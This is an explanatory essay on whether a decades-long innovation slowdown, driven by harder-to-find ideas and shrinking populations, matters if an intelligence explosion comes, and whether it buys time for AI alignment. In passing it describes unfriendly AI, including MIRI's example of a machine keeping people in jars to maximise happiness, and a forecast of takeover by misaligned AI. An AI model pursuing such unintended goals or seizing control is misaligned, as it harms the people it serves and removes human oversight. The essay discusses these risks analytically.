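# Innovation slowdowns and the intelligence explosion: would a slump matter, and would it buy time for safe AI?

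## What the two arguments say

An innovation slowdown is a decades-long fall in the rate at which new technology raises what an economy can produce. Many economists expect one this century because new ideas are getting harder to find and because populations are likely to shrink, leaving fewer researchers. Some people who study artificial intelligence expect that in the same decades machines will outdo humans at nearly all intellectual work. If growth fell from 3% a year to 1% and stayed there for fifty years, would someone who expects superhuman AI within that time have any reason to care?

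If we set AI aside, an innovation slump would clearly matter. After fifty years, an economy growing at 3% a year would be about 4.4 times its starting size. At 1% a year it would be about 1.6 times its starting size, or three-eighths as large as it would have been at 3%.

Some people who expect AI to improve itself think the slowdown hardly matters, because the effects of such AI will soon far outweigh it (the irrelevance argument). Others think the slowdown is good news, because it leaves more time to learn how to make AI safe (the extra-time argument).

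### The terms

In an innovation slowdown, or slump for short, technical progress slows, but invention continues and people need not get poorer. An economy growing at 1% a year still doubles in seventy years. Stagnation is the extreme case, in which innovation and growth per person come close to zero. Growth also comes from adding workers and machines, so the question above rests on the assumption that the whole drop from 3% to 1% comes from slower technical progress.

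The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design one better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

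How explosive this is depends on the timing. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each successor needs half as long as the one before. Ten generations then take just under two years. If every generation needs a full year, ten generations take ten years. If the design problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the process peters out. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the whole loop recursive self-improvement, even when the gains peter out. The loop can also involve many systems instead of one machine rewriting its own code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a version in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

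Writers disagree about how fast AI progress must be to count as an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines the term to include exponential growth in AI capabilities. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to actually happen. The two arguments require only a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, because each improvement speeds the next. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds human researchers or computing power.

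A singularity is a change so deep that earlier forecasts lose their value. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge did much to popularize the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules," and allowed several routes to it, including brain-computer interfaces and improvements to human biology. The two arguments concern the kind of singularity that an intelligence explosion would cause. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the explosion as the process and the singularity as the end state, which is the simplest way to distinguish them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky warns that people also use "singularity" for a general speed-up of the economy, which can happen without anything in the economy being smarter than a human.

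By 2026 company leaders were saying that the singularity had begun. "We're now, like, in the singularity," Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said the same to a meeting of the International Monetary Fund in October, in a speech he published as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). Clark described a speeding-up of science for which bankers and policymakers should prepare, which is milder than Vinge's new reality. He also noted that for half a century most countries have faced falling research productivity (the proportional progress that a given amount of research effort yields) while the number of researchers has grown rapidly.

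Friendly AI is the older name for very capable AI whose goals are good for people, and unfriendly AI is its opposite. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long worked on the problem, describes a demanding aim, which is AI that would stay safe even after an intelligence explosion. An AI can be unfriendly without being spiteful, because makers who mean well can fail to give it the goals they intended. In one of MIRI's examples, a machine told to maximise human happiness might rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Yudkowsky adds the difficulty of keeping the machine's goals the same while it rewrites itself.

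Alignment is now the name for the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Its meaning differs slightly from that of the earlier term, since makers can intend something bad, but both reflect a hope for powerful AI that benefits people.

Good saw the difficulty in 1965, when he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vinge quotes the whole sentence, but Yudkowsky and MIRI both end the quotation just before that condition, which is odd because it is what they worry about most.

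### Slumps, recessions, stalls and pauses

In a recession, spending falls, firms lay off workers and leave machines idle, and the economy produces less than it could for a year or two. People still know how to make what they made before, so output recovers when spending does. In an innovation slump, everyone may have a job, but the amount the economy can produce grows too slowly.

AI could also stall while medicine, farming and other fields kept advancing. Vinge described what such a stall in AI might look like when he imagined the signs that no singularity was coming, though he thought progress in general would end too. In his scenario, computer hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work it needed. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up." A lasting stall in AI would prevent an intelligence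 explosion whether or not other fields kept advancing. A general slump in innovation would not necessarily prevent one, since AI research might continue briskly while little else in the economy improved.

In a deliberate pause, governments or companies decide to hold back AI and leave everything else alone. Ord lists possible restrictions, such as a limit on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory stops at particular levels of capability, and bans on certain ways of using AI to improve AI. The people who design a pause can exempt alignment research, but nobody chooses how hard a slump hits AI laboratories, alignment researchers or vaccine makers. A good argument for pausing AI therefore isn't enough to justify welcoming a slump.

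### The irrelevance argument

The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a reply to people who fear that falling birth rates will do great harm, partly by leaving the world with fewer inventors. Set out in premises, it runs:

1. An intelligence explosion will probably come before the slump does much harm.
2. The effects of the explosion will dwarf those of the slump.
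3. The slump will not much change whether the explosion comes, when it comes or how well it goes.

So people can ignore the slump.

The first premise is about when the explosion will happen, which matters because the losses from a slump build up slowly. Ten years after growth falls from 3% to 1%, the economy is about 18% smaller than it would have been. The gap is 32% after twenty years and more than 60% after fifty. Someone who expects the explosion within ten years therefore has a much smaller loss to dismiss than someone who expects it in fifty, though both expect it "within that time."

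Premise 2 is about the size of the slump's effect. Fifty years at 1% yield as much growth as about seventeen years at 3%, so the slump in the opening question would set the world back some thirty-three years. That is a lot by ordinary standards, but AI that can speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). At that pace, the world would make up the missing thirty-three years in a year or two. The premise would also hold if the explosion ended in human extinction, because the growth rate in the decades before it would then matter even less.

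Alexander's essay leaves the third premise unstated, but its conclusion depends on it. If the explosion is coming and will dwarf everything else, a slump that delayed it from 2040 to 2070 would not be negligible, because it would change the date of the largest event in history. A slump that did not change the date would also matter if it left governments poorer and more quarrelsome and they handled the explosion worse as a result.

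A slump would still make people poorer in the meantime, and *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* grants that the concern about innovation is real. The conclusion is that anyone thinking about the year 2100 has more important things to worry about than the growth rate.

### The extra-time argument

It is possible to agree that the explosion will dwarf everything else and still draw the opposite lesson. If so much depends on the explosion, then anything that shifts the odds of its going well matters a great deal, and a slump might shift them the right way. In this argument, which Yudkowsky raised in 2013, "unsafe AI" means AI capable of setting off an intelligence explosion whose goals nobody has managed to align:

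1. The outcome turns on whether people work out how to make AI safe before someone builds unsafe AI.
2. A slump delays unsafe AI.
3. A slump delays safety work less.
4. Waiting does not add greater dangers or costs.

So a slump helps.

Under the first premise, the outcome depends on the relative speeds of progress towards unsafe AI and towards a working method of alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that at today's pace unsafe AI is twenty years away and alignment is twenty-five, so unsafe AI comes first. If a slump halves the pace of both kinds of research, unsafe AI takes forty years and alignment takes fifty. Unsafe AI still comes first, with the same bad result two decades later.

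Suppose instead that the slump halves the pace of AI research but slows alignment research by only a fifth. Alignment now takes about thirty-one years and arrives with almost nine years to spare. If the slump slowed alignment research by two-fifths, that would still be less than the slowdown in AI research, but alignment would take nearly forty-two years and come too late. Premise 3 therefore needs "less" to mean enough less for alignment to arrive in time. If alignment would have come first without the slump, the extra time doesn't change which comes first.

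Premise 4 covers what else happens during the delay. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases remain threats during a slump, and people keep dying of illnesses that faster science might have cured. Good's abstract begins with nearly the opposite belief: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Someone who agrees with that sentence can accept the other three premises and still fear a slump.

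The conclusion is about an unplanned slump. A person can welcome such a slump, on balance, without thinking that anyone should try to cause one.

Premise 3 of the irrelevance argument is in tension with premise 2 of the extra-time argument, because under the first the slump barely changes when advanced AI arrives, and under the second it delays that arrival. Anyone who wants both conclusions has to find a delay that is too small to matter but large enough to help make AI safe.

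## What an innovation slowdown is and why one is expected

People use "innovation slowdown" for at least three things: fewer new ideas a year, slower growth in output per person, and less progress per researcher. These need not happen together. Suppose a country has 1,000 researchers and a technology score of 100, and the researchers add 2 points this year. Some decades later the score is 200, and 4,000 researchers add 4 points a year. The score still grows 2% a year, but each researcher adds half as many points as before.

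If each point is one new idea, the country now gets twice as many new ideas a year as it used to. By quadrupling its research workforce, it has kept technology growing by 2% a year, so incomes can rise as fast as ever. But each researcher now contributes only a quarter as much to that growth, which means research productivity has fallen by three-quarters. Growth would slow if the country couldn't keep expanding its research workforce this way.

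In both arguments, the slump is a slowdown in the growth of technology, which output per person measures imperfectly. In *The Wealth of Working Nations*, Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2024) point out that ageing makes this measure increasingly misleading, and they prefer output per adult aged 15 to 64. If output per working-age adult grows by 1.5% a year while the working-age share of the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, output per person grows by only about 1%, even though innovation hasn't slowed. Output per hour also changes with recessions and investment in machinery, so one strong or weak year is little evidence of a change in innovation.

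### From research to growth

Economists describe the link between research and growth with an idea production function. The economist Charles Jones has worked on these functions since the 1990s. The version in Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, is, with R for research effort:

growth rate of A = α × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers getting in each other's way. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 3/4, they make about 1.7 times as much, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a given research team produces the same percentage growth forever. If β is 3, the same team produces growth one-eighth as fast once technology has doubled.

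Long-run growth follows in a few steps. Suppose technology grows at a steady rate g while research effort grows at a steady rate n. The left-hand side of the equation is then constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. R^λ grows at λ times n, and A^β grows at β times g. The two can cancel out only if λn = βg, and therefore:

g = λn / β

Steady growth therefore requires ever more research. With λ at 1 and β at 3, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology growing by 1% a year. A country that doubles its research budget once and then holds it there gets only a temporary boost to growth, because long-run growth depends on how fast research effort grows.

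If research effort stops growing, technology keeps improving, but more and more slowly. With the same exponents, growth that starts at 1% a year falls to 0.4% after fifty years and to 0.25% after a hundred. So a research workforce that levels off is enough to cause a slump, even if the population doesn't shrink.

### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

All of this depends on β being above zero. The best-known evidence for this is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They measured research productivity in particular products and firms, and in the American economy as a whole. For each case, they divided a growth rate, such as the yearly rise in crop yields, by the number of researchers behind it. They calculated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so that rising salaries would not count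 as more research effort.

Their most famous case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Chipmakers kept up this pace for decades, but doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity has fallen about eighteenfold. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in crop research, in medical research and at most of the firms they studied. For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen about 41-fold, halving roughly every thirteen years.

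National figures alone could make ideas seem harder to find when they aren't. If an economy spreads its researchers over more and more kinds of product, total research effort could rise sharply while research on each product stays as productive as ever. The studies of single products rule out this explanation for the products they cover.

Research effort on chips rose eighteenfold mainly because chips improved so much. Density doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before, which corresponds to a β of about 0.2. For ideas in general, Jones takes from the 2020 study a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4, which means they get harder to find far faster for each doubling of technology than ideas for improving chips do.

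There is a dispute about what it means for ideas to get "harder" to find. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the research, questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. Twenty doublings multiply the number of transistors on a chip by about a million, so the number added each year also rose about a millionfold. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each was adding more than 50,000 times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. By that measure, ideas got much easier to find. Percentages are still the right measure here because the slump is a fall in percentage growth, but that fall doesn't mean researchers achieve less and less in absolute terms.

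Another objection is that statisticians miss much of what digital technology produces. Search engines and online maps cost users nothing, so they barely register in national output, and true growth may be faster than measured growth. This could well explain part of a slowdown in output, but not much of the fall in research productivity. Of the 41-fold fall, a factor of 23 comes from the rise in research effort, and slower measured growth accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.8. Even if hidden digital output offset all of that slower growth, research productivity would still have fallen 23-fold. True growth would have had to increase 23-fold to keep research productivity steady, and nobody thinks that happened. The objection also doesn't apply to chips, where output is measured by counting transistors.

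Mismeasured research effort would be a more serious problem. Official figures probably miss much of the tinkering that farmers and mechanics did in the 1930s, and if so, effort has risen less than 23-fold. The uncounted tinkering is unlikely to account for most of the rise, but including it could make β somewhat smaller.

The most hopeful objection is that new fields restore easy discoveries. Engineers had already made most of the possible improvements to the vacuum tube when the transistor gave them a fresh start. Research could get harder within each field without getting harder across the whole economy, provided that new fields open often enough. The national figures suggest that this hasn't happened, because they include the fields that opened after the 1930s, such as computing, and research productivity still fell. A future field could still be richer in easy discoveries than any of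 those.

Growth held up fairly well through all this because research effort grew so fast. Rich countries sent a larger share of their people into research, and more countries joined in. Neither trend can go on forever. Suppose one person in a hundred does research, the population is constant, and research effort has to double every thirteen years to keep growth steady. Everybody would be a researcher in less than ninety years. After that, research effort could grow only if the population did.

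### Growth with a shrinking population

The growth formula λn/β holds only when research effort is growing. With a negative n, it gives negative growth, as though people were forgetting what they know. But the right-hand side of the idea production function is always positive, so technology never goes backwards. To work out what happens when n is negative, Jones assumed for simplicity that people have ideas while they work, so research effort rises and falls with the whole population.

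The reasoning is easiest to follow with A^β in place of A. Rearranging the function shows that A^β rises each year by an amount proportional to R^λ. If research effort is constant, these yearly gains are all the same size, and technology improves without limit, although ever more slowly. If research effort shrinks by a fixed percentage a year, each gain is smaller than the last by a fixed percentage too. Gains that shrink in this way add up to a finite total, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never gets past 2. Technology approaches a ceiling:

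final A = starting A × (1 + βg / λη)^(1/β)

Here g is the initial growth rate and η is the rate of population decline. If both are 1% a year, the ceiling is 59% above today's level when λ = 1 and β = 3, and 91% above it when λ = 3/4 and β = 2. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes.

A shrinking population puts a ceiling on income even if ideas don't get harder to find (β = 0). In that case, income would grow steadily forever with a constant population, but would level off at about 2.7 times today's level if the population shrank by 1% a year.

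Jones says that technology needs 85 to 133 years to rise halfway to its ceiling when ideas get harder to find, but those figures assume a population that shrinks by 0.5% a year. If it shrinks by 1% a year, his formula gives about 50 to 73 years. In that case, with β at 3, technology growth would fall from 1% to about 0.3% a year within fifty years. With a constant population it would still fall to 0.4%, so most of the slowdown in the first half-century comes from research effort no longer growing. The difference is much larger later. In a hundred years, technology with a constant population would reach the ceiling that it never quite reaches with a shrinking one, and it would keep rising.

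Jones argues that a shrinking population would not keep getting richer by having more machines and buildings per person. This capital wears out by perhaps 3% or 5% a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1% or less, so any surplus would wear out faster than the population fell.

Jones also modeled a society in which parents choose how many children to have and a government can change their incentives. If the society adopts the best possible policy early enough, it returns to growth in both population and income, but if it waits too long, even that policy leaves it stuck with an Empty Planet. This result depends more on the details of the model than the ceiling does.

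### When the population will shrink

Rich countries need about 2.1 children per woman to keep their populations constant in the long run. The number is higher where more children die young. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development think tank, the UN's central projection is that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and fall to 10.2 billion by 2100.

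Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the peak will come much sooner. They conclude that global fertility is probably already below replacement, for the first time in history. The journalist Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two expect population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Population keeps growing for decades after fertility drops below replacement because the large generations already born have not yet had their children. Aris also reports that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, or 9.3% fewer.

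The claim about 2026 depends on a small difference between fertility and the replacement rate. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the replacement rate for the whole world at about 2.20. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three current estimates of actual fertility of 2.2, 2.25 and 2.29. It also notes that birth registration is only 77% complete across 194 countries, and with data this incomplete nobody can be sure of a difference of 0.1 births per woman. But whether fertility fell below replacement in 2026 or will do so in 2035 matters less than whether it keeps falling afterwards.

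Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick have stronger evidence on that. They split fertility records since 1950 from 236 countries and territories into a part common to all of them and a separate trend for each. The common part peaked in 1978. Of the separate trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. Fertility has recently fallen fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. They conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They name slow growth as a main economic consequence.

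Geruso and Spears (2026) found, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, that where the number of children women have over their lifetimes has fallen low, it hasn't rebounded. This lifetime number is steadier than the number of births in any one year. Payments to parents can raise a single year's births a good deal without changing the lifetime number much, for instance when couples have the same children sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also expect only a small rebound unless society changes greatly. They guess about 1 child per woman in East Asia, 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe.

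Population projections diverge widely after 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026), from an international research institute near Vienna, describes projections to 2300. In the central one, the population peaks around 2080, hardly falls before 2100, and then drops by 58% to about 4.2 billion by 2300. That is a decline of a little over 0.4% a year, less than half the 1% in Jones's example. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion people to more than 15 billion. The central figure deserves little trust because small differences in fertility compound over two centuries.

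World population may also be the wrong number to watch, since Jones notes that growth depends on the population of the countries that produce new ideas. Many of those countries are already shrinking or soon will be, which would bring the slump forward. But billions of people live in countries that do little research today, and research effort could grow for decades if more of them took it up. In a commentary that IIASA summarised in 2026, the demographers Wolfgang Lutz and Guillaume Marois agree that the evidence gives no reason to expect a rebound, but argue that persistently low fertility can be sustainable and even economically desirable. For innovation, better education could offset falling numbers for a while, since R counts only researchers, not the whole population. It can't do so indefinitely, for the same reason that a country can't keep raising the share of its people who do research.

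### How much innovation is left

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (2023), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson tried to estimate how much innovation is still to come. He assumed that the world finds new innovations at a rate proportional to the size of its economy. Under that assumption, an economy that shrinks forever produces only a finite amount of innovation. Hanson asked how long a growing economy would take to produce the same amount.

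Start two economies at the same size, which we can call 1. One doubles every D years and the other halves every H years. Over T years, the growing economy produces a total of (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1). Over all future time, the shrinking one produces H / ln 2. Set the two equal, cancel ln 2, and 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives Hanson's formula:

T = D × log2(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 23.9 years since 1980. Suppose it keeps doing so for another thirty years and then starts halving every sixty years. T is then about 43 years, meaning that the whole decline would produce as much innovation as about 43 more years of growth. Adding the thirty years before the decline gives as much innovation as about 73 years of uninterrupted growth, which would last until about 2097.

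Hanson took the halving time from fertility, with thirty years to a generation:

| Children per woman | Economy halves every | Innovation after the switch | Total, with the switch 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.77 | 120 years | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

(For the last row Hanson gives 1.68 children, which fits a replacement rate of 2.0. The other two rows fit 2.1, and so does 1.77.)

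Making the decline four times as slow adds only 34 years' worth, because the total depends on the logarithm of H. The date of the switch matters more, since each year of delay adds a full year's worth. Hanson's thirty years fit the peak that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect around 2056. If the switch comes in the mid-2080s, as the UN's central projection would suggest, and the economy then halves every sixty years, the total rises to about 103 years' worth. Under IIASA's central projection, with a peak around 2080 and then a halving about every 160 years, it is about 124. Hanson's confidence that more careful analysis would leave no more than a century's worth therefore looks too strong, though the total is finite in every case.

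These are years in a growing world, so each contains more innovation than the last. One reader of Overcoming Bias counted in years at today's pace instead and got 150 by adding the thirty years before the switch to twice the halving time. That figure leaves out the growth before the switch and slightly overstates the innovation after it. On Hanson's own assumptions, the 73 years' worth equals about 254 years at today's pace, so "less than a century of innovation left" sounds bleaker than it is.

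Hanson's estimate is a little too high for a different reason, which he acknowledges. Real growth would slow gradually before the peak rather than continue at full speed until then. The estimate also doesn't cover what happens if the population eventually recovers. In an earlier post, quoted in Scanalyst's *What Does a Declining Population Mean for Economic Growth?*, he argued that innovation would not return to its old pace until the economy had regained its old size, and perhaps later if the habit of innovating had died out.

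Another reader objected that even a slower rate of innovation is still positive, so productivity would keep rising forever. Jones's calculations show why it would keep rising but approach a ceiling.

The assumption that innovation depends on the size of the economy drew more serious criticism. One reader of Overcoming Bias thought that causation had mostly run the other way, with innovation making larger populations possible. On this view, a tenth of the people could innovate more than we do today if they had better institutions. For most of history, better farming did allow more people to live, so the fact that population and technology rose together doesn't show which caused which. Places where something other than technology fixed the size of the population would be better evidence. Jones mentions two that the economist Michael Kremer discussed in 1993, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island,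 which rising seas had cut off from the Australian mainland. Over thousands of years the Tasmanians lost some of their technology, and the people of Flinders Island died out. This suggests that small isolated groups struggle to keep and extend what they know. But two islands are weak evidence about a world of several billion people with libraries, and Kremer thought that such losses of knowledge mattered little for the world as a whole.

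Another reader offered the Black Death as a counterexample, and it does show that a smaller population can stay as inventive for a century or so, since Europe lost half its people and then had the Renaissance. But the plague was a sudden loss from which the population later recovered, whereas Jones and Hanson describe a decline that never stops. The survivors also had twice as much land each, and a falling birth rate wouldn't give a modern research laboratory that advantage.

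Hanson sees one way for innovation to continue, which is for human-level AI to become cheap enough before the decline goes too far. Machines could then replace the missing people, so R would no longer depend on how many children people have. In 2023 he thought it would be "quite a challenge" to build such AI in time, and that policies to slow AI would make it even harder. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also allow that AI could change their outlook.

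## The argument that an intelligence explosion makes a slowdown irrelevant

Alexander gives two reasons not to worry much about how smaller populations will affect innovation. One is that an intelligence explosion or something like it is coming. The other is unrelated to AI, and it is a weaker reason to dismiss the slump than it seems.

### Alexander's case

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, Alexander argues that population size affects innovation less than other factors do, the most important being that researchers find the easy discoveries first. He points out that the century from 1820 to 1920 produced the railroad, the car, electricity, radio and the airplane, when the world had 10–20% of today's population. About half of the inventions he lists came from Britain, whose population was then about 0.3% of today's world population.

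Alexander estimates that the research workforce has to grow about tenfold each century to keep science moving at the same speed. If the workforce doesn't grow, he reckons, science will move at a tenth of its current speed after a century. If innovation is going to fall to 10% of its present level by 2100 anyway, then educated countries losing 30% of their people would make it fall to 7% instead, and he finds it hard to worry about so small a difference.

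The 10% is probably too low, even if the tenfold estimate is right, because slower research also uses up the easy discoveries more slowly. In Jones's idea production function, with λ at 1, if the workforce needed to grow tenfold over a century to keep up the old pace but stayed the same size, progress would still be at about 30% of that pace at the end of the century. With 30% fewer researchers, it would be at least 21%. Alexander admits that his number is "probably way off", and the correction doesn't change his main point, since population is still the smaller influence.

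But the slump as a whole would be large. If better technology now raises incomes by 2% a year, Alexander's figures imply that this would fall to 0.2% by 2100 with today's population and to 0.14% with the smaller one. Fifty years at those two rates would produce incomes only 3% apart, but fifty years at 0.2% instead of 2% would leave incomes 59% lower. Depopulation looks minor here only because the rest of the slump is so large, so the comparison might ease worries about birth rates but not about innovation.

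Alexander calls the singularity his real argument for ignoring the slump. He writes that "2100 is not a real year" because he expects a singularity before then, unless humanity dies of something else first. He thinks it will probably come through AI, and otherwise through genetic engineering for intelligence, and he gives a 5–10% chance that neither brings one. Even if these technologies fell short of a singularity, he thinks they would probably change the world too much for underpopulation to be worth forecasting.

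The remaining 90–95% covers genetic engineering as well as an intelligence explosion, and genetic engineering would work much more slowly. Children engineered in 2050 would start doing research in the mid-2070s, after decades of slump.

Alexander's more recent forecasts also leave more room for a long wait. In *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045, defining AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance that more than fifty years will pass between AGI and AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year. This implies at least a 25% chance that no such AI will exist in 2076. That is a very high bar, though, and growth could become extraordinary without AI reaching it. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and economic growth takes off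 around 2040.

Others have reached similar conclusions by different routes. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said in a 2025 conversation with his co-host Rodriguez that he doesn't worry about falling fertility "at all". He expects AI to replace humans in the labour market in the coming decades, before a shortage of people can do serious harm. He called this view fairly unusual, and thought that people who expect AI to be a bust had good reason to ask whether falling fertility is a problem.

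The economist Scott Sumner, in *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, is much less sure what AI will do. He leans towards thinking superintelligence may not be possible soon. But he also considers a middle scenario in which billions of robots with human-level intelligence do almost all the work, and even that would transform society. Fertility might fall further because people had many other ways to enjoy themselves, or it might rise because machines made raising children easy and parents no longer had jobs. He compares AI to an event horizon, beyond which it is almost impossible to forecast any social trend.

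Sumner's event horizon limits what people can predict, but a slump might still change life beyond it a great deal. Not knowing how justifies ignoring the slump only if it is as likely to make things better as worse, and sometimes there are reasons to expect one more than the other.

### Three meanings of "irrelevant"

People who call the slump irrelevant could mean that the intelligence explosion will come first, that its effects will be larger, or that it will undo the slump's effects. Each of these claims can be true when the others are false.

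The strongest version of the irrelevance argument is about timing. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect world population to peak in 2056. If the explosion came in 2045, machines would take over research before human researchers became scarce. The part of the slump that comes from depopulation would then never happen, and nobody would need to prepare for it. But this argument covers only part of the slump. American research productivity has been falling since the 1930s, so some of the slump has already happened.

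The larger effect of an intelligence explosion doesn't by itself make a slowdown irrelevant. Suppose a slump delays a cancer drug from 2035 to 2045, and an explosion in 2050 then cures every cancer. The explosion does far more good than the drug, but it comes too late for the people the drug would have saved between 2035 and 2045. Knowing which problem is larger is still useful to someone who has to choose between them.

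An intelligence explosion could erase the slump's effects on technology, because the world would make up decades of lost progress within a few years. It is harder to see how the explosion would undo the slump's effects on politics.

Suppose growth falls in 2030 and the explosion comes in 2045. For fifteen years, governments have had little new money to spend, so giving more to pensioners has meant giving less to someone else. Political parties have got used to blocking each other, and two rival powers have abandoned their arms-control talks. Then AI begins to produce new kinds of weapons every few months. The explosion comes before the slump has done most of its damage to incomes, its effects are much larger, and it soon makes up for the lost technology. But the two powers now have to agree on inspecting each other's data centres, and they still don't trust each other.

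There is some reason to take this case seriously. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the philosopher William MacAskill thinks that people in a growing economy are more willing to make sacrifices for the future, and that when growth slows, they guard what they have and fight over who gets what. He worries that this fighting would slow growth further, but the same habits would also make AI harder to govern.

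Governments would have little time to recover once the explosion began. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, describes the changes of the last century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Faster technological progress doesn't make people think faster, so some measures, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion. MacAskill also argues, in Forethought's *Better Futures*, that persistent path-dependence is likely soon, so the choices people make around then would have lasting effects. If he is right, an explosion could make the slump's political damage permanent.

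However, aligned AI might help governments repair themselves. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that people can leave many, but not all, of the explosion's problems to aligned superintelligence. A poorer government might also have less to spend on racing its rivals to build AI. Any estimate of how badly a slump would damage politics is a guess.

However, a slump wouldn't have to lower the chance of a good explosion by much to matter. Suppose a good explosion would do a hundred times as much good as the slump does direct harm. Lowering the chance of a good explosion by one percentage point would then do as much harm as the slump does directly. If the explosion would do ten thousand times as much good, a hundredth of a percentage point is enough. So the larger the explosion, the harder it is to be sure that the slump is irrelevant. The slump could also raise the chance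 of a good explosion, as proponents of the extra-time argument hope.

### MacAskill and Lifland on the odds

MacAskill took stagnation much more seriously than Alexander did in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. In an endnote, he divided the possible futures up to 2100 into four:

- growth slows, tending towards stagnation (35%)
- growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI (30%)
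- growth continues at about 2–4% a year (25%)
- a global catastrophe kills billions of people (10%)

He stressed that these numbers were extraordinarily uncertain, and expected to disagree with several of them by the time the book came out.

The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, thought the 35% estimate was far too high and put the chance of stagnation at 5%. The combined forecast of five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, was also 5%, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 10%. Lifland was one of the five, so the group's forecast is not fully independent support for his.

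Much of the disagreement is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Lifland thought there was an 80% chance of it by 2100 if no catastrophe came first, which left at most a 20% chance of stagnation. He thought stagnation had a one-in-four chance in a world without transformative AI, so the chance of stagnation was 5%.

MacAskill didn't give a separate probability for transformative AI. Lifland inferred about 33% by adding MacAskill's 30% for faster growth to his 3% for a takeover by misaligned AI. The 35% for stagnation must then fall entirely within the remaining 67%, so stagnation is about 52% likely without transformative AI.

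| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | about 33% | 80% |
| Stagnation, if no transformative AI | about 52% | 25% |
| Stagnation this century | 35% | 5% |
| Expected length of stagnation | over 1,000 years | 600 years |

The longer humanity is stuck with dangerous weapons and no good defence against them, the more likely it is to destroy itself. Lifland concluded that MacAskill overrated this danger by roughly ten times. MacAskill's estimate of the chance of stagnation is seven times Lifland's, and Lifland treated MacAskill's expected length of stagnation as about 1.5 times his own. Multiplying the two gives 10.5.

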